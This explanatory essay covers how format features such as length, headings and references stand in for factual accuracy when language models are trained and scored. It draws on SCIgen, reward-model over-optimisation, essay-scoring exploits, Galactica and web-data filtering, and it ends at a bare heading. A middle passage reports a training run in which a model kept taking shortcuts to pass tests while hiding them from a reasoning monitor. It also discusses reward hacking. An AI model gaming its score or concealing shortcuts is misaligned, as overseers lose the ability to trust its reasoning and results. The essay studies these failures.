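# Format as a Stand-in for Factual Accuracy in Training and Testing Language Models

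## Format, factual accuracy and grounding

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write like an expert about almost any technical subject. Developers train and test them with scores, many of which depend on how a text looks (its length, headings, technical tone and references), sometimes more than on whether its claims are true. Software could already imitate the look of technical writing without regard to truth in 2005, when three graduate students at MIT, Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, wrote SCIgen, a program that generates random computer-science papers with graphs, figures and citations.

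SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, which is a list of rewriting rules. A rule might replace "sentence" with a template that has gaps in it, and other rules fill each gap with a randomly chosen jargon term, such as "Byzantine fault tolerance". The program applies rules until no gaps remain. The rules put nouns where nouns belong but don't ensure that the sentences make sense. One abstract includes the words "we confirm that SMPs can be made stochastic, cacheable, and interposable" (SMPs are computers whose processors share a memory). The program's home page at the university's computer science laboratory, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, gives the aim as "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence".

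The students sent two of these papers to WMSCI 2005, a conference whose bulk e-mails had annoyed them. The organisers rejected one and accepted the other, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy", according to MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade*. They accepted it as a non-reviewed paper, so the acceptance doesn't show that a referee read "Rooter" and believed it. The organisers withdrew the invitation when the story got out. The students travelled to Orlando anyway and gave randomly generated talks at the same hotel, using fake names and moustaches, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*.

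Other people's use of the program was more serious. In February 2014, the publishers Springer and IEEE were removing some 120 papers from their databases after the French researcher Cyril Labbé pointed out that SCIgen had written them, according to Physics Today's *More than 120 fake science papers removed from databases* (2014). Labbé and Guillaume Cabanac later searched the literature systematically and found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers, as reported in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (2021). The publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently deleted 34, but they still offered the other 197 without any warning, sometimes for sale. SCIgen papers made up only about 75 per million papers in information and computing sciences, but some of the fraudsters had edited the bibliographies to cite genuine papers, presumably to raise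 somebody's citation count. By January 2025 the tally had passed 280, according to Cabanac's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025).

The *target* of a selection process, training method or test is what its designers want from a text. For language models, the target here is mainly that the claims are true and supported. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that the designers use in place of the target, usually because it is easier to measure. A *format feature* is a property that a reader can see without knowing whether the text is true, such as length, headings, tone or the presence of references. SCIgen papers have all the usual format features of a computer-science paper, including a list of references, so they will score well on any proxy made up only of format features.

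*Factual accuracy* is the degree to which the claims in a text are true. Most SCIgen sentences make no claim that could be true or false, and anyone who knows the field will notice this after reading a paragraph. A language model's sentences nearly always make sense, but any of them may be false, and the false ones read just like the true ones.

### Supported claims and true claims

A claim is *grounded* if an identified source supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a test. Along with a sentence *s*, a system has to supply a passage *P* from a body of documents. The sentence is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*", with *s* read as of a particular time. The time matters for sentences like "George Harrison died over 15 years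 ago". If *P* is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of the album *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968, then "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released" passes. The paragraph never states his age, but a hearer can calculate it from the dates. If a chatbot replies "he was 25 years old", one first has to work out from the conversation who "he" is and what time is meant, then test the full sentence.

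Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality out of the test, and they avoid judging whether *s* is true. Whether a claim is grounded is therefore a separate question from whether it is true. As Karpowicz (2025) writes in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, "a correct answer can lack support, and a supported answer can be false".

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked who holds an office today and is given a passage that names the previous holder. If the model copies the name, its answer is faithful to the passage but out of date. If it gives the newer name, the answer may be correct, but the passage does not support it. If the question were who held the office *according to the document*, the old name would be the right answer.

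An answer can pass the "according to" test and still be wrong if its source contains a mistake, and such sources are easy to find. Traditional solder, the metal that joins components to a circuit board, is a mixture of 63% tin and 37% lead. It melts at 183 °C, a figure that *Database for Solder Properties with Emphasis on New Lead-free Solders* (Siewert, Liu and colleagues, 2002) reproduces from many separate publications. The engineering reference site eFunda gives 176 °C for the same mixture. An answer of "176 °C" with a link to that page passes the test but is wrong by seven degrees.

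Some notation makes the relation exact. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), *R* ⊨ *c* means that a reference text *R* gives sufficient evidence for a claim *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that it contradicts *c*. A claim can fail the first condition without meeting the second, since *R* may simply be silent. One can then mark an answer as faulty by either of two rules:

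- Faithfulness: the answer is faulty if *R* fails to support any one of its claims.
- Factual correctness: the answer is faulty only if one of its claims contradicts *R* or is untrue.

Both rules pass a bare correct answer, and both fail an answer whose core is wrong or a correct answer with a false detail added. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference doesn't mention, which the first rule fails and the second passes. Both rules also depend on *R* being right. If *R* were the eFunda page, the true answer "183 °C" would contradict it and, read literally, both rules would fail it.

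"Hallucination", the usual word for a model's errors, covers both kinds of error. It first meant text that the input did not support, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term came to include text that is factually wrong regardless of the input. Surveys now often separate the two meanings again. For example, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes "factuality hallucination" from "faithfulness hallucination".

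*Fabrication* is narrower than either. It is a specific claim, figure or reference that the model made up. Karpowicz gives the example of a model that has information about trade talks between two countries but not about their outcome, and answers that the talks produced an agreement cutting tariffs by 15%. Even if that figure turned out to be correct, it would still be a fabrication, because the model had no support for it. Fabricated references are the easiest to confirm, because the cited work either exists or doesn't. Retraction Watch, a site that follows corrections to the scientific record, has reported them in published papers too.

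### How developers make and test a model

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to each word that actually comes next. This procedure has no separate signal for truth, so a page with 176 °C moves the model towards "176" just as a page with 183 °C moves it towards "183". *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) makes the same point about training in general. In *fine-tuning*, developers continue the training on a much smaller set of example questions with the kind of answer they want. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a *reward model*, a second model trained on comparisons between answers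 to predict which one people prefer.

There are four main ways to test a language model. With an *answer key*, a program or a person compares the model's answer with a known correct one, which suits questions that have a single short answer. With *human votes*, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. An *AI judge* is a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. A *rubric* is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and a text's score is the weight of the criteria it meets, usually as a share of the total. Developers can also use any of the four to compute the score in reinforcement learning, so a weakness in the method can affect both how a model learns and how well it does in tests.

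### Two answers about solder

A small example shows how these measures can diverge. It is an invention, and no model wrote either answer. The question is: at what temperature does eutectic tin-lead solder melt? ("Eutectic", from the Greek for "easily melted", describes the proportions of a mixture that give the lowest melting point.)

Answer A reads "183 °C". It contains one claim, which is true.

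Answer B has headings, bullet points and two references, one of them to a work that does not exist. It contains six claims:

| Claim in answer B | True or false |
|---|---|
| The solder is 63% tin and 37% lead | True |
| A eutectic alloy melts at a single temperature | True |
| Pure tin melts at 232 °C | True |
| Pure lead melts at 327 °C | True |
| The solder melts at 217 °C | False: 183 °C |
| More tin always lowers the melting point | False: only up to about 62% tin |

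The first claim is true by trade standards. The exact eutectic proportion is 61.9% tin, according to Princeton University's *Materials and Structure*, but manufacturers sell the eutectic alloy as 63/37.

Both false claims are plausible. Siewert and colleagues list 217 °C as the melting temperature of a real lead-free solder of tin, silver and copper, so a reader may half remember the number from a data sheet. The claim about tin is true over more than half the range. According to LibreTexts' *Liquid-Solid Phase Diagrams*, a cooling molten mixture first forms solid metal at about 275 °C with 20% tin, about 250 °C with 33% tin and 183 °C with 62% tin. Above 62% tin, the temperature rises again, to 232 °C for pure tin.

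A careful reader could catch this second error without outside knowledge. B gives melting points of 217 °C for the solder, which is 63% tin, and 232 °C for pure tin, so adding tin must at some point raise the melting point. The 217 °C figure, which is what the question asked for, can be caught only with an outside source. It is below the melting points of both metals, as a eutectic temperature should be, and it is consistent with the true claims.

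A is accurate but ungrounded, since it cites nothing. Four of B's six claims are accurate. B's fabricated reference cannot ground anything, because there is no passage *P* to put into the "according to" test. A reader has to open the real reference to find out whether it supports the claim beside it.

A reader who knows nothing about solder cannot tell from the page whether 183 or 217 is correct, and so has to choose between the answers by their visible features. B is longer, explains what "eutectic" means, compares the solder with the two pure metals, and seems to show where its information came from. Preferring B on these grounds is reasonable, because a person who can write a tidy paragraph on tin-lead alloys, with sources, usually does know the temperature at which the solder melts, and the work of writing it all out is some evidence of care. The inference is much weaker when a program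 can produce the headings, surrounding facts and references with almost no work.

Light checking may not help much either. A reader who checks one of B's six claims at random has a two-in-three chance of picking a true one. A reader who checks two has a two-in-five chance (4/6 × 3/5) of finding both true, and will then seem to have good reason to believe the 217 °C figure.

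## Why optimisation favours what can be measured

A reader who picks the longer of the two solder answers makes one mistake, but a training algorithm that takes its scores from such readers repeats it over many thousands of answers, each time shifting the model a little towards whatever scored well. Economists and social scientists described this kind of effect long before anyone trained a language model.

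The best-known description comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, in "Problems of Monetary Management" (1975). Past data had shown a stable relation between interest rates and the amount of money people and firms wanted to hold. In the early 1970s the Bank tried to use this relation to control money growth, and the relation broke down. Goodhart concluded, half as a joke, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody tries to use it for control. The regularity had come from how banks and their customers behaved before the Bank tried to use it, and the new policy gave them reasons to behave differently.

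Donald Campbell, a psychologist who worked on evaluating government programmes, similarly argued in "Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change" (1979) that the more weight officials put on a number, the more people will tamper with it and the more it will distort the work it should monitor. One of his examples is a scheme in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, where contractors taught struggling pupils for fees that depended on gains in test scores, and taught them the answers to questions that would be on the test. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be good indicators in schools whose teachers aimed at general competence.

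### Dividing effort between two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, supplied a way to calculate how much damage a measure will do, which Goodhart and Campbell do not give. They modelled an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure some of them better than others. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Both can be right, because pay for one task affects both how hard people work and how they divide their attention.

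A small version of the model has a writer who puts effort *f* into format and effort *t* into truth. The effort costs the writer

(*f*² + *t*²)/2 + γ*ft*.

The squares make each additional unit of effort harder than the last. If γ is positive, work on one task also makes the other more costly, as it does when both have to fit into the same afternoon. The writer receives *af* + *bt*, where *a* is the rate for format and *b* the rate for truth. At the best choice, one more unit of effort on either task earns exactly what it costs:

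*a* = *f* + γ*t* and *b* = *t* + γ*f*.

Solving the two equations gives

*t* = (*b* − γ*a*)/(1 − γ²) and *f* = (*a* − γ*b*)/(1 − γ²),

as long as γ lies between −1 and 1 and neither effort comes out negative. The rate for format appears in the formula for truth with a minus sign in front of it. With γ = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, the results are:

| Rate for format, *a* | Effort on format, *f* | Effort on truth, *t* | Effort on truth if γ = 0 |
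|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

The reward for truth is 0.4 per unit in every row, yet the effort spent on it falls to zero, because an hour spent checking facts is an hour not spent on headings, which earn twice as much reward. In the last column γ is zero, so the two tasks don't compete and the reward rate for format doesn't affect the effort spent on truth.

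An employer who wants the old level of truth at *a* = 0.8 has to raise *b* from 0.4 to 0.7 or cut *a* back to 0.2. If truth can't be measured, the employer can only cut *a*, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show how far. With this cost function and no noise in the measurement, the best rate for format is its worth to the employer minus γ times the worth of truth. Suppose a unit of format is worth 0.8, because a clear layout does help readers, and a unit of truth is worth 0.6. Suppose also that the 0.4 is the writer's own wish to get things right. The best rate is then 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. If the employer paid format's full worth of 0.8, the writer would put no effort into truth.

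Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result applies when a job has no value without the unmeasured task and the worker finds an hour on either task equally hard. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the worker's attention to it, so a flat wage is best, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom use it to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. Commercial buyers, who can specify and monitor quality more easily, often offer one.

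For a language model, which doesn't get tired, "effort" means the use of limited resources such as words or web searches. If an answer of limited length includes a summary table, it has fewer words left for qualifications. A system limited to ten web searches can't use the same search to find a new reference and to check an earlier one. In both cases γ is positive. It can also be close to zero, since a model that has learned the melting point of solder can write "183 °C" as easily under a heading as without one.

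### Proxies that leave part of the target out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a system optimises an incomplete proxy for as long as it can. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, each with a minimum value. The person's utility *U* is continuous and rises with every attribute. The possible states *s* of the world are those where *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. The function *C* is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so the attributes cannot all increase without limit. The proxy is a continuous function of fewer than *L* of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. The system raises the proxy step by step, moving only through possible states, until it reaches or approaches the highest value available.

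The main theorem links two conditions, each of which holds exactly when the other does:

- For every level of utility *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- For every *u*, every such proxy and every attribute that the proxy omits, optimisation drives utility to *u* or lower in the limit, provided that the omitted attribute's floor is low enough.

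Since *u* can be any number, the loss has no bound, regardless of which attributes the proxy includes or which optimisation algorithm is used.

The proof of the harmful direction is short. Compactness guarantees that, among the possible states with utility of at least *u*, some state has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute in that state frees resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score than any possible state with utility of at least *u*, so its own utility must be below *u*. The states with the best proxy scores therefore all have utility below *u*.

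Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers measure only the first two, and the system maximises their sum as a proxy for utility. Suppose that these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7, so that utility is 16. As the system shifts resources to the measured pair, utility rises to a peak of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is then only 10, so the system keeps shifting resources. The proxy reaches its maximum of 14.1 when diversity and well-being are both zero. Utility is then also 14.1, which is lower than at the start. The same rise and fall occurs whichever two attributes the designers measure.

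The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to text. Competition between attributes is built into *C*, so the case γ = 0 never arises. The result holds in the limit, but real training runs stop after a finite number of steps. The proxy also ignores the omitted attribute entirely, whereas most scores for text depend at least slightly on truth, if only because graders catch occasional errors.

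A proxy can still have this problem when it includes the target. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is about proxies that reward the goal in full and add a small reward for something useful on the way there. In one example, reaching the goal gives a large reward *M*, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy also gives *M*/20 for each step spent at the halfway point, the agent gets the highest average reward by staying there for good. References in a text are also a means to an end. They are useful because they let a reader check claims, but a score that gives a small reward for each one, checked or not, may favour adding references over checking them.

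### Measuring the rise and fall

None of this theory predicts when a real language model would start to get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurement of that point. The most direct method would be to optimise a model against a reward model and ask people at each stage whether the answers were still improving. This would take a huge number of human judgements, because the differences are small and the curves need many points.

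The researchers replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, which labelled pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score throughout, which cost almost nothing. They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

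They measured the amount of optimisation by the distance *d* between the original and the optimised model, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score *R*, set to zero at the start, followed two simple curves:

- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

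Here α and β are constants that depend on, among other things, the size of the proxy model and the amount of data used to train it. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1. If the formula holds that far out, the second curve returns to zero at *e* ≈ 2.7 times its peak distance, and beyond that the optimised model is worse than the one the developers started with.

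The proxy score keeps rising after true reward has peaked, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell when the peak has passed. *Reward hacking* is a rise in the score being optimised while the target stays flat or falls, and it can happen with rubrics as well as with reward models. *Over-optimisation* is the part of the curve where true reward falls as proxy reward rises. In the experiments, larger proxy models and more training data raised the peak but didn't remove the decline.

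Later work found the same pattern in methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons between answers. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, had GPT-4 judge the results of such methods and found that the reinforcement-learning formula described the win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic curve in the divergence itself. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not cure the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so penalising one known format feature is not a reliable fix.

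*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points to a gap in the original experiment. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Developers would need one to decide how many human judgements to buy.

The gold model limits what the experiment shows about truth because it predicts human preferences. A falling gold score means that people would probably like the answers less, but errors they don't notice, such as giving 217 °C as the melting point of solder, would not necessarily lower the score.

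### Nonsense essays and silent shortcuts

Computer scoring of student essays is a clearer example, because anyone can see that the high-scoring essay is bad. Testing companies build programs that measure features of an essay, such as its length, vocabulary and sentence structure, and they fit the weights of those features to marks from human graders. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, spent years testing these programs, and Michael Winerip described one set of tests in *The New York Times* in 2012. The e-rater program of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test, gave the top mark of 6 to a 716-word essay that Perelman had padded with more than a dozen nonsensical sentences. A well-argued essay of 567 words got a 5. The program didn't check facts either, so a student could date the War of 1812 to 1945 without losing marks.

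In 2014 Perelman and students from MIT and Harvard built BABEL, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator. It takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense, much as SCIgen does for computer science. *The Chronicle of Higher Education* reported that an essay generated from the word "privacy" scored 5.4 out of 6 on a commercial scoring product. Researchers at ETS later built a filter to catch BABEL essays. Such a filter removes one generator's output, but it doesn't enable the scoring program to check whether an essay's historical claims are true.

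Essay-scoring companies defend their programs by citing close agreement with human graders. That agreement was measured on essays by students who were trying to write well, where long words and long paragraphs often go with knowledge and effort. BABEL generates essays that have the long words without the knowledge or effort.

In October 2026, Google reported a case in which the proxy was part of a model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a high grade without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the case. It was published alongside Dragan and Popa's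 *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage.

During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, which a developer counting those words would have seen as a large improvement, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

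This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Training evidently removed the mention more easily than the shortcut. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's policy, which is to avoid using the output of its reasoning monitors as a training signal. In Campbell's terms, Google keeps an indicator reliable by not attaching rewards to it.

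### When a proxy does no harm

Every score is a proxy, even one based on an expert's opinion or an answer key, which may contain mistakes. Testing and training can still work with proxies, because the damage depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised, how closely it follows the target, and whether gains on it come at the target's expense.

Light optimisation usually helps. Both of Gao and colleagues' curves rise at first, and a developer who stops early keeps the gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a local version of this. If a proxy is made of the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use, and the system doesn't waste resources, then a small enough improvement in the proxy also improves utility. The designers then have to choose a new proxy, because the attributes that matter most will have changed.

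A close correlation between score and accuracy also helps. Suppose the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and a program picks the best-scoring of *n* answers. Expected accuracy then rises, in standard deviations, by ρ times the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For *n* = 16 that maximum is about 1.77, so with ρ = 0.5 the chosen answer is on average 0.88 standard deviations more accurate than a random one. For *n* = 1,000 the gain is 1.62 standard deviations. Under this assumption, choosing from more answers never lowers expected accuracy, and a weak correlation only makes the gain smaller.

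Developers estimate ρ from ordinary answers, but strong optimisation produces unusual ones. A link between tidy layout and correct facts that holds for human writers may not hold for a model, as with the two solder answers. The BABEL essays are the extreme case, because no student would write them and the scorer and human graders disagree completely about them.

Work on format does not always compete with work on truth, and can even help it. If γ is −0.5 in the effort example, work on format makes work on truth easier, and raising *a* from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts *t* from 0.67 to 1.07. A rule that each claim must appear next to the passage that supports it could work this way, because a writer who has found the passage has already done much of the checking. Where tasks do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured ones to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to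 another. For example, a publisher could pay a designer by the page and a fact-checker by the month.

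## Pretraining on documents selected for their style

Pretraining is the first stage at which a language model can learn the style of expert writing without the facts. The training score measures how well the model predicts the next word of existing documents, and learning common patterns of form improves that score far more than learning rare facts. Because nobody can read trillions of words, developers also select the documents with software that responds partly to style.

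### What next-word prediction teaches first

At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the possible next one. If it assigned probability *q* to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −log₂ *q* bits. The penalty is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024. Training lowers the total penalty over all documents, so the value of learning a pattern depends on how many bits it takes off the penalty each time and how often it occurs.

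Suppose a short biography contains the words "She was born on", followed by a date. For simplicity, suppose each date is a single token in a vocabulary of 50,000. A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of 15.6 bits on the date. A model that has learned only that a date comes next spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, and its loss is 8.5 bits. If it has also learned her birthday, its loss is zero.

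Learning the form therefore saves 7.1 bits per biography, or 7.1 million bits over a million biographies. Learning a woman's birthday saves another 8.5 bits, but only once if she appears in a single biography.

The same applies to technical writing. Millions of papers end with a list of surnames, years and titles, so a model learns early what a reference looks like and can produce one without any information about whether the work exists. It also learns facts that many pages repeat, such as the melting point of tin-lead solder, but the melting point of an alloy that one laboratory measured once is much harder to learn.

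### A lower bound on errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a pretrained model would make mistakes even if every training document were correct. They divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to *E*.

The proof compares writing with the easier task of telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test in which half the items come from the training documents and the other half are random members of *E*. One can turn the language model into a judge for this test by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. If the judge gets a share *m* of the items wrong, then

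err ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their frequency in the training documents.

The judge can accept an error or reject a valid statement. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model writes accepted errors at least as often as they turn up among random errors. If δ is small, the model gives the rejected statements about as much total probability as the training documents do. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so valid statements account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, and the rest belongs to errors. Adding the probabilities of the accepted and rejected errors gives the bound.

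Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is also small for many kinds of fact. A birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 wrong ones.

The bound therefore depends on how well a judge could tell valid text from errors. Kalai and colleagues contrast "Greetings. How can I help?" with "Greatings. How kan eye help?" Spelling follows common patterns, so a judge learns to reject the second sentence and a pretrained model rarely writes it. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a judge who hasn't seen a particular person's birthday can't do better than chance. Pretraining thus removes errors that readers would notice on sight but leaves many that they would find only by checking the facts.

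For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues give a bound in terms of the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. Suppose ten birthday notices mention Ana four times, Ben four times, and Chen and Dina once each. Two of the ten are singletons, so the rate is 20%. The idea builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. By this estimate, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people who don't appear in the training data, and a guess at any of their birthdays has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

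With *N* training examples, a singleton rate of sr and at least *k* wrong answers to each question, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/*k* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

For ten notices, the third term is far above 1, so the bound is useless. For 100 million notices with the same singleton rate, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%, less δ. Kalai and colleagues show that an algorithm with δ = 0 can keep the error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

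In their own example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, to give Kalai's birthday in the form day-month, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers followed the requested format but were wrong, since the birthday is in autumn.

The result applies to any method that fits a model to the distribution of its training text, not only to predicting one word at a time. It doesn't make errors inevitable in finished products, because a program that answers from a database of questions and answers and otherwise says "I don't know" would make none, though it would imitate the training text poorly. Later training can move a model in that direction, but it has had limited success, which Kalai and colleagues blame on tests that penalise "I don't know".

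### Galactica

In November 2022, Meta released a model trained almost entirely on scientific writing. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes the training data as 106 billion tokens, with 83% from 48 million papers and only 1% from general web pages. The researchers argued that models trained on unselected web text may repeat its misinformation, which is undesirable in science. They used document type as a proxy for truth, which was sensible because papers are on average more reliable than web pages.

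They also put every reference between special markers, so that a user could prompt the model for a citation at any point in a text. In one test, the model had to predict the next reference in papers it hadn't seen. It gave the correct one 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search system. Taylor and colleagues took this as a sign that language models could replace search engines for such work. But when a search system fails, it returns the wrong paper from its index, while a language model may write the title of a paper that doesn't exist. Taylor and colleagues had noticed that their smaller models were prone to this when citing papers by title.

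Galactica's other results were good for the time. It wrote 68.2% of 434 well-known equations correctly from their names, against 49.0% for GPT-3. It was also tested on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Galactica chose the true answer to 26% of the questions, while OPT and BLOOM, two general models of the period, scored 21% and 19%. Taylor and colleagues concluded from Galactica's low score that bad training data can't be the only reason models do poorly on this test, which fits the later result of Kalai and colleagues. They left the checking of outputs to future work.

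Meta launched a public demo with the paper and promoted the model's ability to summarise literature and write encyclopedia articles. Testers soon posted articles that sounded plausible but were wrong. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked about subjects he knew and reported that the answers were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Another user got an article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* noted that the code remained available.

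Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the users. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" he wrote in a tweet that Stuff (2022) reproduced. Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model* that he admired the research but saw a risk of large-scale fakery, and would have preferred a fuller assessment before the demo.

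LeCun had a point about the evidence. People post the worst outputs they can find, so those examples don't show how often the model is wrong. The paper's own figures are a better guide. In its citation test, nearly two-thirds of the model's references differed from the ones the writers had chosen. Some were probably reasonable alternatives, but a reader would have had to look up each one to find out.

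### Grading web pages for educational value

There are too few scientific papers to train the largest models, so developers take most of their text from the web and try to pick out the better pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually complete account of this process. The researchers work at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and data, and they started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

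The filtering began with simple rules. One drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, and another drops it if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Both rules use only format, and they work well for removing menus, advertisements and lists of keywords. The remaining text became FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens.

The team then selected a smaller dataset, FineWeb-Edu, in four steps:

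1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, graded 460,000 random pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. The researchers trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these grades. An existing program turned each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression learned to predict the grade from the numbers.
3. They tested the classifier on the other 50,000 pages, treating Llama's grades as correct. At telling pages graded 3 or higher from the rest, it scored 82% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed pages and false alarms.
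4. They ran the classifier on all of FineWeb, rounded its scores to whole numbers and kept the pages with 3 or more.

The result has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original. The filtering uses a small classifier because running a 70-billion-parameter model on all of FineWeb would cost too much.

The instructions tell Llama to add points one at a time. A page gets points for information relevant to education, coherence, concepts that appear in school curricula, a "clear and consistent writing style" and being easy to follow. A page that resembles a textbook chapter with exercises can get four points. No point depends on whether the information is correct. The instructions also tell Llama to score pages with primary and middle school in mind, because the researchers wanted to stop it from favouring highly technical pages such as paper abstracts.

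A tidy school-level page that gave the melting point of tin-lead solder as 176 °C would meet the same criteria as one that gave the correct 183 °C. Llama might give a page a lower grade if it detected an error, but its instructions don't ask it to check for errors. The small classifier is even less likely to detect them, because it was trained to predict the grades and its underlying model can process at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time.

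Selecting documents this way made the trained model better at predicting academic prose and worse at predicting conversation. Penedo and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. On papers from a physics and mathematics archive, perplexity fell from 32.3 for a model trained on FineWeb to 23.4 for one trained on the filtered FineWeb-Edu. On Reddit posts, it rose from 23.8 to 29.9.

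### What the classifiers respond to

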